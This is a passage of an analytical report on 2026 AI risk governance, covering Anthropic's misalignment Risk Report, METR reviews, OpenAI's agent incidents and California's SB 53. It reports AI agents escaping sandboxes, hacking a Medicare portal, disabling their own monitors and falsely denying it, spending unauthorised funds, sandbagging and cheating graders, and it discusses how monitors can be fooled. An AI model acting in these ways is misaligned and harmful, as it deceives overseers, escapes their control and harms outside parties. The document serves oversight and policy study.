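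A model that knew where the gaps were could do even better. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of them, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It adds that Mythos 5 and Model 2 didn't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This is weak support for Claim 1, since a model with strong covert capabilities could know about the weaknesses and not disclose them.

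Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic would notice, given that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations and the company found out only from a later search.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports Claim 1 but weakens the case for relying on alignment tests. The company trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek the highest score by any means. The model cheated more when it thought something was grading it, and otherwise still looked fairly well aligned. It cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when told that it was being tested for cheating, so a recognisable test would have understated the problem. But it often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test required it. Anyone who read that reasoning could have discovered this, so the model wasn't covert in the sense of Claim 1.

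### How one error spreads

Suppose severe pervasive misalignment has a 10 percent probability before testing, and the tests find nothing. If the model can't hide the misalignment, and tests would reveal it 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6 percent. If the model can hide it so well that tests would reveal it only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

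The safeguards also become less effective, because people can't stop what they don't notice. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and the arrows show how they change if Claim 1 is false.

| Misalignment | Probability that it exists | Chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Chance that safeguards fail | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1% | 10% → 50% | 0.01% → 0.05% |
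| Unknown, pervasive | 0.6% → 8% | 10% | 50% → 90% | 0.03% → 0.7% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 7% → 18% | 2% | 10% → 50% | 0.01% → 0.2% |
| Total | | | | 0.05% → about 1% |

(The context-dependent row starts from a probability of 20 percent, with tests that would reveal the problem 70 percent of the time if Claim 1 is true and 10 percent if it is false.)

The total rises nearly twentyfold, although no factor for the safeguards rises more than fivefold. Most of the increase comes from pervasive misalignment, where the error makes both the tests and the safeguards less reliable.

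Compared with the expected risk if Claim 1 were certain, a 5 percent chance that it is false would double the risk, to about 0.1 percent, and a 30 percent chance would multiply it by six. Anthropic's word "unlikely" could describe either chance, so a reader can accept it and still not know how much risk remains.

The example does not change the column for the chance of catastrophe without safeguards. If the models were so limited that every figure in that column were a tenth as large, the total would be only about 0.1 percent, even if Claim 1 were false.

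### Why the rating rose

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June it wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that its assessment "remains that risk is low". But the August report and September's system card for Mythos 5.1 both present "low" as an increase from "very low".

The main reason for the increase was the UK AISI test in July, whose transcripts Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed when it published the report. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it was choosing "low" because it had become less certain. This was sensible, since a surprising incident suggests that the people assessing a model understand it less well than they thought. But the rating partly reflects a general doubt that isn't in any of the eight claims, so an outsider can't work out what would lower or raise it.

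Mowshowitz finds it hard to see how the arguments support even a rating of "very low". The total risk includes deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates "low", so the total can't be "very low". Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but notes that these words have no strict definitions. Without strict definitions, the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about the rating.

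No known deployment decision depended on the change. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 two months earlier and limited access because the model was so good at hacking, a danger for which the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. They were responding to the incidents, not to the change.

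This kind of argument was most closely tied to the decision whether to let staff use Model 2. Anthropic reviewed the risk beforehand and began with a limited deployment where its controls were better. The review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and drew most of its evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes it but suggests that it should perhaps be the main review, because internal use may pose the greatest danger.

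### METR's verdict

METR published its review of the misalignment argument on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

One of their objections is that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is more damaging than a dispute over any one claim, because if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this one is safe.

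They also concluded, from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic said it left out specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and future training data. That is reasonable, but the omission gave readers of the public version too favourable a view of the evidence for Claim 5.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep potentially misaligned AI under control, had already questioned the reliability of the alignment assessment for Mythos Preview. It argued that such assessments weren't yet critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. METR accepted the August rating for a similar reason.

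Limited capability is a good reason to tolerate weak evidence for now, but this argument will stop holding as models improve. It also isn't independent of Claim 1. A model that becomes better at planning and hacking may also become better at hiding what it does, so both protections could fail in the same generation of models. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe would rise just as the arrows began to apply. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

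A company that relies on such an argument should therefore say in advance which test result would lead it to abandon the argument. Mowshowitz asks for something similar on the pathway in which a model hides weaknesses in code. Anthropic expects to be able to counter this and says it would invest what was needed, but Mowshowitz wants to know when it would do so and what it would then do.

### What reviewers may see and publish

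The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could check its reasoning but not the underlying data. METR had more access in some earlier reviews. For its first, in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

| Work by METR at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could block |
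|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Publication of the review, or any passage |
| Review of the automated-research argument, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team sees them | No veto over publication |

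The embedded team has six members, whom Anthropic has given company hardware and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

A veto is worse for readers than redaction because it can hide the existence of a review. Letting a company withdraw from a review without the reviewer announcing it would cause the same problem. Reviewers could reduce this problem by announcing each engagement at the start, with a date by which they expect to publish, so that readers could at least ask about a review that never appeared.

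Redaction is less of a problem if the reviewer can describe its effect, as METR could in November. METR also did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, apart from cases noted in the text, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

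A company can also revise its own report before criticism of it appears. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section on automated research and recommended the review of the original version. Publishing reviews of both versions lets a company correct its mistakes without hiding that it made them.

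### What access can add

Outside review can help before the reviewers reach any conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company was collecting transcripts to send to METR when it found the break-in its first search had missed. A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Reading the Risk Report alone wouldn't have revealed either problem.

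Apollo Research argues that outsiders should examine the training run as well as the finished model. They would look at intermediate versions, the training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Their findings would bear directly on the part of Claim 3 where Anthropic argues that its training is somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden pervasive misalignment. A model that has learned to hide its aims may pass a final test, but an earlier version might have shown them.

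Such access creates a security risk, because every outsider with a login gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. Having the embedded team work on Anthropic's hardware may also reduce the risk, though giving reviewers broad access always carries some.

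Even with the best access, METR could not stop a deployment at Anthropic, so Apollo's concern that findings may have little influence on decisions still applies.

### Is METR independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators employee-like access in September and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government and can call on the law. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, so METR's staff know they could lose access if they displease the company.

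Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Gyges sees a further link to AI companies through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

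The concern about social ties is reasonable even if nobody at METR has acted improperly. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and Anthropic has said that its evaluators should hold no shares in it. These rules don't cover close friendships or former partners. Gyges argues that an accountant would generally have to step aside in such cases, and that METR could adopt the same rule for its embedded team without much difficulty.

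Gyges's other complaint is that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to oversee a company with thousands. This may be the easiest problem to fix, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But hiring takes time, and six embedded people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does. If Anthropic chose which part, the six could be honest and thorough and still miss the main problem.

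METR's published work is some evidence that its judgement is independent. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and October 2026, and in November it found that the company's models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please the company would probably not have published these findings. Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating all three times. Three reviews aren't enough to tell whether the ratings were simply right or METR finds it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion.

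Gyges's point about authority would hold even if METR were completely independent, because a company can accept every criticism of its evidence and still deploy the model. For now, METR's main power is to embarrass the company publicly for doing so, which works only if the public can understand the criticism.

### Publishing the evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. AI companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which is socially and legally hard to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast development, could join the debate over safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, because a weak or overly friendly investigation would be easier to spot.

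This would answer part of Gyges's objection, because readers who can examine the data need less trust in the person who collected it, regardless of that person's friendships. Readers would still have to trust METR to report the data honestly and not leave out the worst of it.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to start by trying to verify or falsify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks most of these claims are too general for that, and would rather have investigators start by forming their own hypotheses and collecting evidence. Claim 1, for example, says that models are "unlikely" to have "strong" covert capabilities, which nobody can falsify until Anthropic says what level counts as strong. But an investigator could measure how often a model completes a forbidden side task without a monitor detecting it, and publish the rate, the tasks and the monitor's mistakes. Comparing that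 rate with the next model's would show whether the claim was becoming harder to defend.

Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it had used. Publishing a list of gaps in Anthropic's monitoring could also teach a future model how to avoid detection. METR partly got around this problem in its October review by stating that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, without describing them. Anthropic could also publish each weakness after fixing it, when the details would be less useful to a model trying to evade the monitors.

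## Agents used inside AI companies

AI companies use new agents for their own coding and research before releasing them to the public. These agents can change the company's software, run experiments and sometimes alter the systems that staff use to monitor them. An evaluation finished just before public release comes after this internal deployment. If the company never releases the model, it may never do a release evaluation.

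### Conditions for internal use

Anthropic reviewed the risk of Model 2 before letting staff use it, and restricted that use at first. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before they use it to help build the next one. But it doesn't cover other internal work, and two weeks may be too short to discover misconduct. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

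OpenAI has set conditions on where its agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems in an internal hacking test, the company began isolating its research systems more strictly and limiting their network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the strictest controls apply to cyber-related work and to Astra, a line of models that may reach a critical level of hacking ability. Many workloads had to stop until staff moved them to upgraded environments.

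A rule about the environment an agent runs in can work even if tests misjudge the model, because the agent can't attack outsiders as long as its isolation holds. But isolation doesn't protect the company's own code, which an internal agent must access to be useful.

### A pause after internal use had begun

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which internal use changed a decision. OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model also did things the company's tests had not caught.

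In one internal evaluation, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to the company's chat app, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post theirs on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. In another task, the model evaded a scanner that had blocked it from using a login credential.

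OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Approving actions one at a time isn't enough for such a model, because each step may look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

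The pause limited the damage and gave OpenAI tests it had not thought to write. But the company didn't publish how many replays it ran or what result would have kept the model out of use, and replaying known failures couldn't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It had not yet discovered several of its agents' incidents from June, so not having seen any was fairly weak evidence that none had happened.

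### METR's assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, whether or not they were about to release anything. It examined their most capable internal models and how each company used and monitored its agents, to find out whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or approval. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that evidence.

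| | Evidence that a rogue deployment was possible | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to check | They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary |
| Motive | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish | METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
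| Opportunity | Monitoring varied in quality, and a human tester could disable or fool it | Agents needed written reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors can read it |

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The evidence on monitoring came partly from a METR employee who stood in for an AI model and attacked Anthropic's systems from inside. The employee disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the employee's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out. This reassurance will no longer hold if models learn to plan complicated actions without writing the plan down.

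METR's conclusion also depends on a company investigating. OpenAI's incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. They weren't rogue deployments in METR's sense, but a small rogue deployment that went unnoticed for that long could grow.

METR published the report two months after the assessment period ended, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Regular assessments suit internal use better than release evaluations, because a company's agents, permissions and monitoring change between releases. But none of the four companies had to restrict its agents because of METR's findings.

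### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, deleted data or kept its access.

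The agent was probably in a training or evaluation run, since OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of such runs. Nobody had deployed it in the usual sense, but it could still reach outsiders through its internet connection, as in UK AISI's July test.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The last date in the table comes from *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

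| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
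| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government has told the public | 97 |

Most of the delay was at OpenAI, which took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia didn't know about the weakness and so couldn't fix it, which left the portal open to human attackers too. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe. Those deadlines may not apply to a breach in Australia, but they suggest that taking a month to report it was slow.

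The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

In June, an internal OpenAI model bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from an unnamed government website. When OpenAI disclosed the case, it said it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic for misalignment (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). These changes would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, or at least revealed it sooner.

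OpenAI also improved its grading. In the hospital-bed case, the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical but continued anyway. The AI grader marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that its graders missed. Rewards of this kind led to simulated attacks in Anthropic's training experiment.

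### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring the company uses to catch misconduct. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describe both cases.

On 3 October an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. The agent treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.

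The second agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, had to move a program to a new setup and match it to an existing project. It removed the program's monitor because the existing project didn't have one, then falsely told the programmer that it hadn't removed it. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October and published both cases on 20 October, much sooner than it had reported the Medicare breach.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction too far, but it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring and making the monitors harder to disable.

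One such test could ask agents to copy a project that lacks several components, including the monitor. If they leave out the monitor about as often as the other missing components, excessive literalness is more likely than evasion. Evasion becomes more plausible if they leave out the monitor, or lie about it, more often than the others. The false denial is harder to explain as literalness because no instruction called for it.

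The company needs to protect the monitor whatever the agent's motive. It could run the monitor outside the software that agents edit, so that removing it requires credentials they don't have. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. Protecting the monitor matters for measurement as well as safety, because misconduct in unmonitored software would be the least likely to appear in the company's records.

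### Turning real use into tests

After an incident, a company can recreate the situation and test whether the next model behaves better. OpenAI did this with its long-running model and found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it safer in real use. Such tests are realistic, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed. A company that trains its models to pass these tests will need new ones, because a good score may then reflect familiarity with the old failures.

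OpenAI also uses ordinary conversations to predict how a new model will behave, as *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes. Researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off, and have the new model write the next reply. They examine the replies for new kinds of misconduct and use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Because the conversations are real, they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

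OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. For GPT-5.4, it registered its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The median error across the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The Decoder reports that the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92 percent of the time.

A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 can still separate a common failure from a rare one, but the error matters near a limit. Suppose a company won't release a model that gives a certain kind of bad reply more than once in 10,000 conversations, and the forecast is 0.8 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1.5 times as high, or 1.2 in 10,000, the model should have failed. To allow for an error of that size, the company would have to require a forecast below about 0.67 in 10,000. Even this isn't very cautious, because 1.5 was the median error and half of the forecasts were further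 off.

Outsiders usually can't see a company's private conversations, but OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection, could be used to make useful forecasts. The blog post *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private ones. With errors of this size, an outside reviewer could use the method to check a company's claim that a failure is ten times rarer in a new model, but not a claim that it is 20 percent rarer.

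OpenAI tests coding agents by simulating the responses of their tools, so nothing the agents do reaches a live system. The company can therefore use the method before an internal rollout, when a test would be most useful. It has tried the method on 120,000 records of internal coding work.

Predicting what an agent will do is harder than predicting a model's reply. The records used for prediction come from earlier models, which may never have reached the situations where a more persistent model causes problems. For example, OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox after an hour, whereas its predecessors stopped trying. A simulation might also miss this behavior if it doesn't contain such a weakness.

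Severe incidents may also be too rare to appear in the simulation. If an agent causes one severe incident per million sessions, 120,000 simulated sessions have only an 11 percent chance of including any. By the 3/n rule, finding none would be compatible with a rate as high as one in 40,000, or 250 incidents in ten million sessions. The simulation is therefore better suited to detecting common misconduct, and the company still needs strict permissions to guard against rare incidents.

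### Why 19 reports are not a rate

On 16 September, OpenAI published its first six reports under the scheme set out in its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 reports. The two monitoring cases came later.

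A single one of the 19 reports can cover many events. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes one report covering 27 occasions on which a model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. Another covers "many" notes about concealing mistakes from the people overseeing the model. Dividing 19 by the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed would give a tiny but meaningless number, because nobody outside the company knows how many events the reports cover or what share of all misconduct the review detected.

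The dates of the reports are also misleading. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, perhaps because the agents used then behaved worse, or because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. The company discovered most of the incidents months later, so the apparent improvement since June may partly reflect incidents it hasn't found yet.

Late discovery of an incident can also make a release evaluation out of date. On 26 June a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September, so the evaluation couldn't have covered it.

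The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI can withhold cases. It acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Researchers and journalists had revealed some incidents first, including one in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity on other government sites but couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

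Outside searches like this could help estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents and the company had already recorded four of them. If those ten are typical, the company detects about 40 percent of incidents, so 19 recorded incidents would imply nearly 50 in total. But outsiders mostly see what agents leave on public websites, so this method wouldn't work for an agent that tampers with a company's own code. To estimate how much of that tampering it misses, the company could plant known examples of misconduct in its records and publish the share its monitors catch, along with the number of sessions the monitors cover.

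Incident counts are even less useful for comparing companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google or Meta. These differences probably reflect what the companies publish more than how their agents behave. A regulator that penalised the company with the most reported incidents would encourage the others to stay silent.

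## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws on release

OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required it and other large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An early dispute under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an agentic coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February.

### A rating for what OpenAI couldn't rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. According to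 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of hacking test. In the most realistic one, a set of simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model with a 5 percent chance per attempt would complete it more often than not. This is a sensible way to look for a dangerous ability, since attackers can also keep trying, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable.

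OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on the test meant to measure consistency, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about 3 attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and said it was applying the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

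### The disputed clause

For a model at this level, the framework requires safeguards against misuse, as well as "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the clause applies only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had already called the clause "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him.

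The clause covers internal use, not public release, so the question is whether OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale without the safeguards. The system card suggests that they may have been. OpenAI monitored all internal use of Codex with its standard tools, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. Its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, while the list of required safeguards beside it doesn't. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguards are meant to address the risk described. But another part of the framework already provides for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating, so the disputed clause adds little under OpenAI's reading.

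The framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the clause applied and made this argument in a safeguards report. It would have needed enough evidence to satisfy the Safety Advisory Group that the risk was low enough. OpenAI instead read the clause as not requiring a report, because the group had judged that the model lacked autonomy.

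### An ability without a test

OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and no threshold for it. It relied on expert judgement and on proxies such as the command-line test Terminal-Bench.

The other evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios and consistently lost coherence between stages. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

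The system card summarises tests by Apollo Research that give a further reason for caution. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research in a simple simulation, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, which is how OpenAI was arguing. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score on a proxy for autonomy is therefore less reassuring, because the model might have underperformed deliberately.

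OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It assumed the model had the relevant hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, yet it assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure it. This difference is partly defensible, because the model had passed every hacking threshold, whereas OpenAI read the proxies for autonomy as negative. But those proxies had no thresholds, so they were weak evidence that the model lacked autonomy. If OpenAI had treated autonomy as cautiously as hacking, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

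The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed" and reported no outcome.

### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also comply with their framework, so a company that fails to follow it violates the law even if nobody has been hurt.

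The other duties concern disclosure:

- When it releases a new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of the part outside evaluators played in it.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
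- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's explanation of its clause, but it would not excuse a failure to comply.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company above the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

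The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require particular tests. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can enforce a precise safeguard, while a general intention to manage risk is much harder to violate.

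In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its new framework under SB 53, so this is now the document that the state would enforce. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, with weaker commitments on outside testing and internal use. The new framework is stricter in one respect, since it covers harms from 50 deaths upwards, whereas the older document is about harm to thousands of people. But it attaches no specific safeguards to its levels of hacking ability, and it describes most of its levels for loss of control as "exploratory". It also has no equivalent of the clause that the Midas Project relied on. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

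### What the law missed in July

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The statute treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

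Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53, now says the law should go further.

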